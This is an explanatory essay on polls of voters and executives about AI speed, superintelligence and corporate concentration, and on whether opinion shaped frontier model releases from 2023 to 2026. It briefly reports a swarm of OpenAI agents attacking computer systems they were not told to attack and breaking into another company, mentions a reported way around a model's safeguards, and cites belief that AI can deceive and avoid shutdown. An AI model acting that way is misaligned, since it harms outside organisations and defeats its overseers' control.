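# What voters and business leaders think of fast-arriving superintelligence held by a few companies, and whether it affects how AI is released

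## What is being asked, and how opinion could affect a release

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, build them, and these companies released new ones quickly through 2026 even though pollsters found that most voters wanted AI to develop more slowly. Many chief executives also said they feared severe harm from AI, beginning with a much-quoted poll at a meeting of CEOs in 2023. The companies did delay, restrict or cancel some releases in 2026, but it is not obvious why.

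Pollsters may ask about how fast AI is developing, whether anyone should build superintelligence, or how much power AI companies hold. A translator may want AI to slow down to protect translators' jobs without having any view on superintelligence, and someone who would welcome superintelligence may still object to two or three firms owning it. A large majority who want AI to slow down is therefore not evidence that most people object to the companies' power.

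### Superintelligence, takeoff and concentration

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, Good reasoned, the machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in 2014 under the name superintelligence and, as *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) recounts, distinguished slow takeoffs from fast ones.

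A fast takeoff is a passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within months or a few years. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that the idea rests on two assumptions that are in tension: that superior intelligence greatly speeds up progress, and that the takeoff takes little time. In the paper's simulations, when the remaining problems were easy, even an agent acting at random soon found the useful steps, and superintelligence was only 1.8 times faster. Intelligence helps far more when there are many possibilities and the evidence is noisy, but progress then requires experiments, which take time in the physical world. This argument seems weaker for AI research, which is done largely on computers.

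That is why so much depends on recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, in its full form without human involvement. People use the term loosely. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that can autonomously design and develop its own successor, and says "We are not there yet". In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that RSI "is starting to happen across the industry". The two statements conflict only if they use the term in the same sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that even extensive AI assistance with research does not yet demonstrate a sustained and highly autonomous process of improvement.

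In the standard model of recursive self-improvement (RSI), a system's capability $A$ grows at the rate $kA^r$, where $k$ is a constant. If $r$ is above 1, $A$ reaches infinity at a finite date, though the infinity need not be taken literally. Ord argues that large improvements alone are not enough to produce such a curve. The time each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time, must also shrink rapidly towards zero. If every new model still takes two months to build, growth can be very fast without ever becoming vertical.

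Concentration means that a few companies control the most capable models and the computing power behind them. RSI could make it worse. Ord notes that a winner-take-all outcome becomes more likely if a developer can turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one. A respondent who tells a pollster that AI companies have too much power may have this in mind or may simply dislike large technology companies, and the pollster can't tell which from that answer.

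### What there is to slow

People who want AI to slow down could want a company to be slower in training new models, using them itself, releasing them generally (to any customer or member of the public), or giving access to more kinds of user.

Amodei's proposal of 12 September 2026 concerned training. He argued that Anthropic should join other companies in slowing the rate at which models gain capabilities, so that safety work can keep up. Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that this "pacing" does not mean that companies stop training models.

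People can easily overlook how companies use their own models before release. Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview internally before any outsider could. In March 2026 it polled 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that the model let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. Even if it was, a company that postpones a release while its own researchers keep using the model does little to slow RSI and may widen its lead over everyone else.

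The public can see whether a model is generally released and how broad access to it is. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected partners because the model is skilled at exploiting software flaws. This restricted release eases the common worry about misuse, because fewer people can use the model, but it adds to another common worry, that a few organisations will have the benefits to themselves.

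### How an attitude could reach a release

Public opinion could affect a release most directly through government. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and Anthropic responded by disabling the models for every customer. The government acted after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners. Voters could influence such decisions if officials took their views into account, though the reason officials gave was national security.

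Courts can also widen or narrow access. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Public attitudes affect court rulings indirectly, through the people who decide to sue and the legislators who write the laws that judges apply.

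Employees can resign and publicly explain why. A few days before Amodei called for a slowdown, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced a resignation over what Coxon considered irresponsible development. The day before the call, Joe Benton, who had left the company's safety team, published a similar explanation. This sequence, reported in Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), is consistent with pressure from staff, but Amodei instead cited the progress of recursive self-improvement (RSI) and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems they had not been told to attack.

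Customers can choose not to buy. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, public since 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, whatever the courts decide.

Investors push in both directions. Anthropic wrote in the same prospectus that some investors may refuse to buy its shares if they find its environmental and social policies inadequate. Pressure for a faster release came during the June export controls, when investors and technology executives complained that the government was giving Chinese developers time to catch up, according to RecentlyHeard's *Anthropic Says Trump Admin Has Lifted Export Controls*.

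Local permission for data centres affects releases indirectly, through the computing power companies need to train and run models. In September 2026 the software company Oracle invoked force majeure, a contract clause for events outside a party's control, over a New Mexico site intended for OpenAI. Environmental groups had opposed the project and regulators had delayed it, according to Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*. Such opposition may move computing power elsewhere without reducing it. Anthropic told investors that it was expanding its data-centre network abroad to reduce its exposure to the American opposition, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*.

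Reputation affects releases mostly through the other routes. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that government action like the June order could damage its standing with customers, partners, employees and investors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies going public list everything that might hurt them, partly to protect themselves against later lawsuits. The warning is therefore evidence that Anthropic and its lawyers thought a loss of reputation possible, but not that fear of one ever held back a model.

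### Tests of influence

Six questions help in telling influence from coincidence.

1. Did a decision change? Essays and signatures are not enough. A company has to train, release or withhold something differently.
2. Did the change follow the shift in opinion? An attitude that voters have held since 2023 cannot by itself explain why a company acted in one particular week of 2026.
3. What reason did the company or government give? Stated reasons can be self-serving, but they are a place to start.
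4. What did it cost the company? Postponing a model that was not ready costs nothing.
5. Can outsiders verify it? Customers can see whether a model is on sale. They cannot see whether a laboratory has slowed its training.
6. Would the risk alone have produced the same decision?

The June export order meets several of these criteria. Anthropic took Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks, at the height of competition with OpenAI, and every customer could see it. But a technical finding triggered the order, the stated reason was security, and no shift in public opinion was involved. The episode is good evidence that the government has power over a release, but not that voters do.

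Amodei's call for pacing falls short on the first question. Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, including desks and laptops, and outsiders can check whether it keeps that promise. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that the company will not slow frontier AI development on its own.

The hardest thing to establish is whether the risk alone would have been enough to change a release. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic says it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. A company that withholds a model because its own engineers find it dangerous does what many voters would like, but voters didn't influence the decision. The same news can also affect both voters and AI researchers. Both groups learned at the same time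 that OpenAI's AI system had broken into another company on its own, when OpenAI disclosed it in July 2026. Companies can also influence the public, since people who tell a pollster that AI frightens them may have heard the head of an AI company say it is frightening.

### How to read a poll

How the pollster found the respondents matters most. Pollsters recruit a probability panel by random selection from a list, so everyone on the list has a known chance of being invited. People join an opt-in panel by choice, often for a small reward. Pollsters then weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex and education. Baker, Brick and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Survey Quality in Today’s Complex Environment*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), explain that weighting on known characteristics does not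 correct for unknown ones, such as attitudes. Their example is people who distrust sharing information and so avoid online panels. This matters for polls about AI because such people may well dislike AI more than their neighbours do.

Wording can greatly change poll results. "Should AI development slow down?" and "Should American companies slow down even if Chinese companies do not?" are both about speed, but they shouldn't be expected to produce the same percentage. Results also depend on how undecided people are counted. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, asked whether federal or state government should lead on regulating AI. 52% chose federal, 15% chose state, and 33% were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure raises the federal share to 78%.

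An advocacy group or AI company that pays for a poll chooses the questions. Even if the fieldwork is honest, the sponsor may ask only questions likely to get the answers it wants, or publish only the answers it likes. Checking the full questionnaire is the best protection against this.

Preference also differs from salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Someone may favour slower AI development when a pollster asks, but never think about it when voting. A legislator can safely ignore a 70% majority if hardly any of those people will base their vote on the issue, while a few hundred angry residents at a planning meeting may stop a data centre.

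Then there is chance. For a probability sample, the margin of error at the usual 95% level of confidence is

$$\text{margin of error} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\text{deff} \times \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of respondents, $p$ is the share giving a certain answer, and deff is the design effect. Pollsters usually set $p$ at 0.5, where the margin is widest. The design effect allows for weighting: a sample in which some people count for more than others carries less information than a simple random sample of the same size.

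Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the numbers for a worked example. The centre interviewed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, in two batches. The first batch had 652 people and a design effect of 1.67, so that

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{1.67 \times \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{652}} \approx 0.0496$$

or about 5 percentage points. (Annenberg prints 4.97; the difference comes from rounding the design effect.) Had 60% of that batch chosen some answer, the true figure would plausibly lie between 55% and 65%. Without the design effect the margin would look like 3.8 points. In effect the 652 interviews are worth about 390.

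The margin of error is about 3.5 points for the full sample, but the same formula gives roughly 10 points for the 157 independents in it. The margin is also larger for changes over time. If two separate polls each have a margin of 3.5 points, the margin on the change between them is about 5, so a three-point rise in the share wanting slower AI may not reflect any real change in opinion.

Even this margin of error covers only the chance variation in who gets sampled, not the error from bad questions or from differences between people who answer and people who do not. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) proposes a wider measure that includes error from non-response, but pollsters rarely print one. The formula does not apply to opt-in polls, because nobody knows any respondent's chance of selection. Some pollsters instead publish a "credibility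 interval", which looks similar, but AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) urges caution because the interval depends on assumptions that may be hard to check.

A show of hands at a CEO meeting is even further from a random sample. The organisers chose whom to invite, the executives chose whether to come, and those in the room could see how their peers were voting. Putting $n = 100$ into the formula, with no design effect, gives a margin of 9.8 points, but the formula assumes a random sample. AAPOR's guidance, quoted in Langer's *Opt-in Online Research* (2026), calls a margin of sampling error on an opt-in or self-identified sample "misleading". The vote has no sampling error as a measure of what the people in the room thought, because everyone who voted is in the count, but its error as an estimate of what chief executives in general think is unknown.

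## 2023 to 2025: the first surveys of voters and chief executives

### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to include every important developer and to be verifiable by outsiders. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to a pause quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

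The letter sought to slow the training of AI models. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not affect other AI research or systems already on the market. A company could have honoured it while releasing models it had already finished training. The signatories also objected to corporate power, saying that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions about developing AI, but a six-month pause would not have changed who owned the models.

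OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded at an MIT event in April, saying the letter missed most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", and that it had waited six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it publicly, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). For a while, OpenAI was doing roughly what the letter asked, but this isn't evidence that the letter influenced it, because Altman did not say it had changed any plan and the six-month wait ended before anyone had signed.

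Six months after the letter, nobody had paused. Gizmodo's *Everything That's Happened in AI Since Open Letter* (2023) listed the advances made since and compared the supposed pause to a starting gun. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, now spoke of "slowing down" AI and put his hopes in a British government summit. The investor Reid Hoffman told Axios that the people who wrote the letter were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. After a year, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had if anything sped up. He could point to an executive order from President Biden on sharing safety tests, a declaration by 28 countries at the British summit, and the European Union's AI Act, but none of these stopped a training run.

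Axios credited the letter with deepening public unease, and unease did grow. When Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed 11,201 members of its probability panel between 31 July and 6 August, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10% were more excited than concerned. In December 2022 the figures had been 38% and 15%. But ChatGPT had come out two weeks before that earlier survey, and GPT-4 came out between the two, so the letter was only one of several things that could have worried people. Some of the worry also predates the letter. Monmouth University found in January 2023, two months before it, that 55% were worried about AI as a threat to human existence, compared with 44% in 2015. Those figures come from AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue of polls that the research group updated until January 2024.

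### What voters said about speed

In four polls, Americans who supported a pause on AI outnumbered those who opposed it by about two to one or more, but support varied by 20 points depending on how pollsters described the pause. In early April 2023, YouGov showed people a message in favour of a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and found 69% in favour and 13% against. About a week later, with modified questions, it found 58% in favour and 23% against. Rethink Priorities, a research group, showed people arguments on both sides and found 51% in favour and 25% against. A July poll asked about a "legally enforced" pause on advanced AI research and found 49% in favour and 25% against.

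The July poll was the first from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank founded that year. YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters online for it from 18 to 21 July. *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reported that 72% preferred slowing down the development of AI and 8% preferred speeding it up. Many articles have since repeated those two numbers, but they seem to come from different questions. AI Impacts lists one question on which 72% wanted to slow the "development and deployment" of AI and 12% wanted to speed both up. On another, which people answered after reading brief arguments, 82% chose going "slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose speeding up. AIPI now gives 82% and 8% on its homepage. The mix-up hardly changes the result, since 72% to 12% is still a wide margin. The first question is more useful here because it mentions deployment, which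 most questions about speed leave out.

In the poll's other well-known result, 82% of respondents agreed that technology executives "can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry", and 13% disagreed. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so the true level of distrust may be somewhat lower. The statement is about who should supervise the companies, so somebody could agree with it and still not mind that only a few companies build the best models.

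AIPI is not a neutral sponsor. Its announcement described its core mission as showing that the public has valid concerns about AI, and said the institute would use polling to build relationships with lawmakers. Axios' *Exclusive poll*, the first report of the results, noted that the institute favours caution. An advocate can still commission an honest poll, and the best check is to compare its results with those of other pollsters.

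Two surveys from 2023 found less support for slowing down than others did, mainly because they offered more answers. In March, the polling company Public First asked 2,052 people whether AI development should speed up, slow down or continue at around the same pace. 33% said it should slow down, 39% preferred the same pace, and 11% wanted it faster. Later that year, the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to artificial minds, asked how people judged the current pace. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49% thought it too fast, 30% thought it fine, 2.5% thought it too slow and 19% were uncertain.

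A clear majority for slowing down therefore depends partly on leaving out the option to keep the present pace. Very few people in any of these polls wanted AI to go faster, but the companies were speeding up. Someone who told Public First in March 2023 that the pace was about right was not approving the faster pace of 2025.

### Superintelligence and the argument about China

AIPI's next YouGov poll, from 2 to 6 September 2023, asked 1,118 voters about superintelligence. Vox reported that 63% said regulation should actively prevent it. People who want superintelligence prevented would presumably object to building it even slowly. But PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* quotes the question as asking whether regulation should aim at "delaying" superintelligence. If the question mentioned delay, some of the 63% may have wanted only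 a delay.

The same poll tested the companies' favourite argument against a slowdown, that China will get there first. AIPI worded this argument in five ways, and Vox reported that a majority rejected it each time. In the version Vox gave figures for, 67% wanted to restrict how powerful AI models can become even if American companies might fall behind China, and 14% disagreed. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, concluded in the institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* that voters were not concerned about falling behind China.

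Voters probably did care about China, since 73% in the same poll wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing and only 9% wanted to let it continue. They seem to have wanted limits on both countries, an option people leave out when they describe AI as a race.

Another pollster, the conservative America's New Majority Project, asked the same people twice whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. After they had considered China becoming the world leader, 33% did, which the group describes as a 14% increase. If it means percentage points, the share was 19% before. So the prospect of Chinese leadership persuaded some people, but two-thirds still did not choose the fastest option. In a June 2024 AIPI poll reported by TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to racing for extremely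 powerful AI. The poll described this approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use, which few people would be likely to oppose.

The September 2023 poll is also relevant to concentration, though its sponsor did not present it that way. Given a choice, 65% of respondents preferred keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors, while 22% preferred providing its benefits to everyone. When asked whether powerful models should be open source, so that anyone could use and modify them, 47% said no and 23% said yes. These answers favour restricted release, which would leave the most capable models with the companies that built them. In July, 82% of voters had not trusted those companies to regulate themselves.

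### Chief executives and business school alumni

In June 2023, a month before AIPI's first poll, the Yale professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld asked 119 chief executives about AI at a virtual summit. They included the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom. According to CNN's report, Egan's *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*, 8% said AI could destroy humanity in five years, 34% said it could in ten years, and 58% said it never could and that they were "not worried".

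The widely quoted 42% is the sum of the first two answers. These executives said that destruction was possible, not that it was likely, so someone who put the risk at 1% could reasonably have given the same answer as someone who put it at 50%. The reported answers also include no option between ten years and never, so anyone who expected the danger in 2050 had no good choice.

On a second question, whether people were overstating the potential for catastrophe, 42% of the executives said yes and 58% said no, the same percentages as on the first question. If the same executives answered both questions, at least 16% of them (58 + 58 − 100) said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the potential for catastrophe was not overstated. Perhaps they had in mind a catastrophe less severe than extinction. The summit took place a few weeks after Altman and other AI leaders had signed a public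 statement on the risk of extinction, so the subject was fresh.

The executives agreed far more about the money. Only 13% thought people were overstating the opportunity of AI. Nobody seems to have asked them whether AI should develop more slowly, whether superintelligence should be built, or whether too few companies controlled it. Most of them ran companies that would buy AI rather than build it, so their fear could slow a release only if it led them to buy less. You can't measure a trend by comparing these 119 people with those who answered Yale's 2026 poll, because different executives may have attended.

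The French business school INSEAD surveyed a larger group in July and August 2023 and found much more enthusiasm. It invited 62,870 alumni, and 1,207 answered. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *What Business Leaders Really Think About Generative AI*, nearly half were more excited than concerned about the rise of AI, 42% were equally excited and concerned, and only 9% were more concerned. Pew asked the American public almost the same question in the same weeks and got nearly opposite results.

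This difference probably reflects, in part, the alumni's seniority, as 68% described themselves as executives or managers and 41% as owners or board members. Other features of the sample may also contribute, since 61% lived in Europe and only 11% in North America, 75% were men, and people who work in information technology and finance were heavily represented. INSEAD calls its results statistically significant, and the chance error on 1,207 answers is small, just under 3 points by the usual formula. But 98% of the people invited did not reply, and alumni who were enjoying ChatGPT may have been readier than others to answer questions about it.

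The alumni worried mostly about what people would do with AI. While 82% were concerned about misuse and 67% about surveillance, hacking and privacy, only 30% were concerned about AI outsmarting humans. Even so, a majority expected large technology companies to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2033. INSEAD described AGI as software with human-like intelligence and capabilities, and 8% of the alumni expected it within two years, 23% in two to five, and 27% in five to ten. The alumni could evidently expect AGI within a decade and still be excited about it.

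### Two surveys in 2025

Two years later, most Americans still wanted companies to develop AI slowly. In the Axios Harris poll of May 2025, 77% of 2,123 adults wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted them to develop it quickly, even if that meant mistakes. The figures are from Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), and the sample size is from AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). Support for going slowly was 91% among baby boomers, 77% in Generation X, 63% among millennials and 74% in Generation Z, the youngest group and the one most used to digital technology.

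The question paired going slowly with getting things right and going fast with making mistakes, and it offered no middle option, so a majority for going slowly was to be expected. The poll shows that Americans did not think faster breakthroughs were worth a lot of errors, which is weaker than wanting the companies to slow down from their actual pace. It also can't show that opinion had hardened since AIPI's 72%, because the questions were so different.

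A probability survey from the same month suggests that attitudes had softened a little in other ways. Gallup (2025) asked 3,007 adults whether they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. About 31% did, up from 21% in 2023, while 41% did not trust them much and 28% did not trust them at all. The share who thought AI does equal amounts of harm and good had risen from 50% to 57%.

The most detailed survey of the period was about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute commissioned it from the polling firm Bryson Gillette, which questioned 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read descriptions of "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts across many tasks, and "superhuman AI", which significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The second description is very close to the usual meaning of superintelligence.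 Most of the results are in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) and the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The split between the first two answers on superhuman AI comes from Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

| How should it be developed? | Superhuman AI | Expert-level AI |
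|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 17% |
| Only once confirmed to be controllable and safe | 34% | 40% |
| Neither for nor against current conditions ("ambiguous") | 16% | 22% |
| Through normal business processes | about 11% | about 12% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |

The remaining few per cent were not sure. (The figures for normal business processes are what is left after subtracting 5% from the firm's totals for people who were "bought in".)

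The institute's headline was that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. That is accurate, but it combines the 30% who opposed ever developing it with the 34% who wanted proof of safety first. Every leading AI company would say it intends to meet that condition, so the two groups would disagree as soon as a company announced that its system was safe.

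The institute's claim that only 5% supported "the status quo of fast, unregulated development" is harder to defend. That figure counts only people who wanted development "as quickly as possible", and those who chose normal business processes could well have thought they were choosing the status quo. Adding them gives 16%, still a small minority. Bryson Gillette's summary also understates support, putting the share in favour of expert-level AI at just under one in ten when the firm's own tables show 17%.

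The survey's margin of error is doubtful too. The firm reports 2.2 points, which is the standard figure for 2,000 people with no adjustment for weighting. The sample was weighted, so the real margin must be somewhat larger. The firm says it selected all respondents at random, but it reached them by text message and through an online panel, and it does not say how people joined the panel.

None of this is enough to explain a gap as large as 64% to 16%. The sponsor's interests matter more for the details. The institute published the results alongside a new statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. It also stressed that people who knew more about AI were more worried, but the firm measured knowledge partly by giving a higher score to respondents who said AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who already feared such behaviour were therefore more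 likely to count as well informed.

Some respondents also supported contradictory policies. Given a list of approaches to advanced AI, 73% of all respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until safety was proven. Among those who work in AI and machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both.

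The survey is more informative than earlier ones about fast takeoff and concentration. Respondents read that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, but few respondents believed it would happen quickly. Most of the opposition to superhuman AI therefore came from people who did not particularly expect a fast takeoff, and their opposition might grow if they came to expect one.

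Sixty-five percent of respondents said that power accumulating in whoever creates the technology was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. This may not reflect a specific concern about a few companies having control, because between 61% and 66% said the same of each of the six risks the survey offered, from human extinction to changes in human values. Respondents may have disliked the whole list without thinking much about any one item. Their ranking of who should decide whether and how to develop such systems is better evidence of opposition to company control. They put international scientific organisations first and the companies fourth, though people with the lowest knowledge scores put the companies first.

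### What experts expected

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from a panel of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and skilled forecasters. The institute asked them how fast they expected AI to advance, but not how fast it should. They compared three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer.

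Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that the experts gave the rapid scenario only a 23% chance. This was a misreading, though the institute's own early wording encouraged it. The institute had asked the experts what share of the panel would, in December 2030, pick each scenario as the closest match to reality, and the average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. An expert who was certain that exactly 23% of the panel would pick the rapid scenario, and therefore that it would lose the vote, would have given the same answer. Readers pointed out the problem in comments on the institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected its report. The experts clearly did not consider rapid progress the most likely outcome, but the probability they gave it is unknown.

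*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. Similar caution had already proved mistaken once. In 2022 the institute asked other experts when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They said 2030, and the institute's best forecasters said 2035, but a Google system did it in July 2025.

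AI's results in mathematics may overstate its progress in other fields, because a computer can check a proof, whereas a cancer drug has to go through trials in patients. The independently developed cures in the rapid scenario have not arrived, and the panel will not vote for another four years. Still, the panel's forecasts probably made the public's worries look less urgent. A legislator who followed both in late 2025 would have heard that most Americans opposed superhuman AI under current conditions, and that most experts did not expect anything like it soon.

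### What the companies released

The table sets the main frontier releases beside the surveys.

| Period | What the surveys found | Main releases |
|---|---|---|
| March to August 2023 | Speed: 72% for slowing, 12% for going faster (AIPI) | GPT-4, Claude 2 |
| September to December 2023 | Superintelligence: 63% for regulation to prevent it (AIPI) | Gemini 1.0 |
| 2024 | Speed: 75% in both parties for a careful approach over racing (AIPI) | Claude 3, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 |
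| January to August 2025 | Speed: 77% for slow and right, 23% for quick with mistakes (Axios Harris) | DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude 4, Grok 4, GPT-5 |
| September to December 2025 | Superintelligence: 64% for never, or only once safe (FLI) | Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 |

This is only a selection of releases, but it shows that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released new frontier models more often in 2025 than in 2023. Other companies joined them, including xAI with Grok and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The question that most divided voters in March 2023 was whether to slow down or carry on at the same pace, but the companies sped up.

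AI companies did postpone some releases. The clearest case involving a frontier model is OpenAI's six-month wait before releasing GPT-4, which came before any of these polls. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice delayed a model whose weights anyone could download, before releasing it on 5 August. Altman said the second delay was for more safety tests, because a company cannot take back published weights. OpenAI also blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, after the Italian data protection authority objected to the company's handling of personal data. Neither OpenAI nor the regulator cited public opinion about the pace of AI in any of these cases, none of which lasted long enough to affect competition much.

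The most likely case of public influence on an AI release involves safety testing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without first giving the British government's AI Security Institute access to it. PauseAI UK, a campaign group, organised a letter from members of parliament accusing Google of breaking its safety commitments. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's own account, says the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months later. Google may have planned to provide that access anyway, and letting government testers in early is a much smaller concession than holding back a product. The release date does not appear to have changed.

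By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development in some circumstances, according to Future of Life Institute reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute is not neutral on pauses, but it was comparing company documents that others can read.

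At least one AI developer knew about the public's views. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter in 2023 that AIPI's first poll appeared to show a divergence between elite and popular opinion, Vox reported. He also publicly wondered how much permission AI developers need before they irrevocably change society. Anthropic released Claude 3 seven months after the poll.

A simpler explanation is that few people acted on the opinions the polls measured, which made the majority easy to ignore. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) noted that AI was the most important political issue for less than 1% of Americans. Fox News asked voters about 16 issues that spring, and AI ranked 13th by level of concern. In Rethink Priorities' April survey, 71% of respondents said that in their daily lives they worried only a little or not at all about the effects of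 AI. Even AIPI's announcement of its first poll called AI "less salient" than other issues.

This seems to explain why nothing happened. The public's use of AI, which people usually cite as evidence that the opinion wasn't real, proves little. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 46% used AI at least weekly, but one person who gives up ChatGPT loses a useful tool without slowing the industry, so it makes sense to keep using it while wanting a rule that applies to every company. Respondents may also have thought the matter was out of their hands, since 67% expected superhuman AI to be developed, while only 16% supported its development under current conditions.

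The companies might also have moved even faster if the public had been enthusiastic. Nobody can observe what they would have released. But a company that held back for fear of the public would have had good reason to say so, because saying so would have been popular, and no company said this between 2023 and 2025.

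## February to June 2026: Anthropic withholds a model and chooses who may use it

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. The same day, it gave its own staff access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April but gave it only to organisations it had picked. It released a version with extra safeguards to the public on 9 June.

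### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, said that if a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons, the company would have to put stricter safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic once described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophe without adequate protection. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that version 3.0 of the policy removes that language. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's existing protections against chemical and biological misuse remain commitments, while protection against states stealing its models became an industry-wide recommendation.

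Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The second reason was an "anti-regulatory political climate". The third was that a single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. The research organisation RAND had judged its highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

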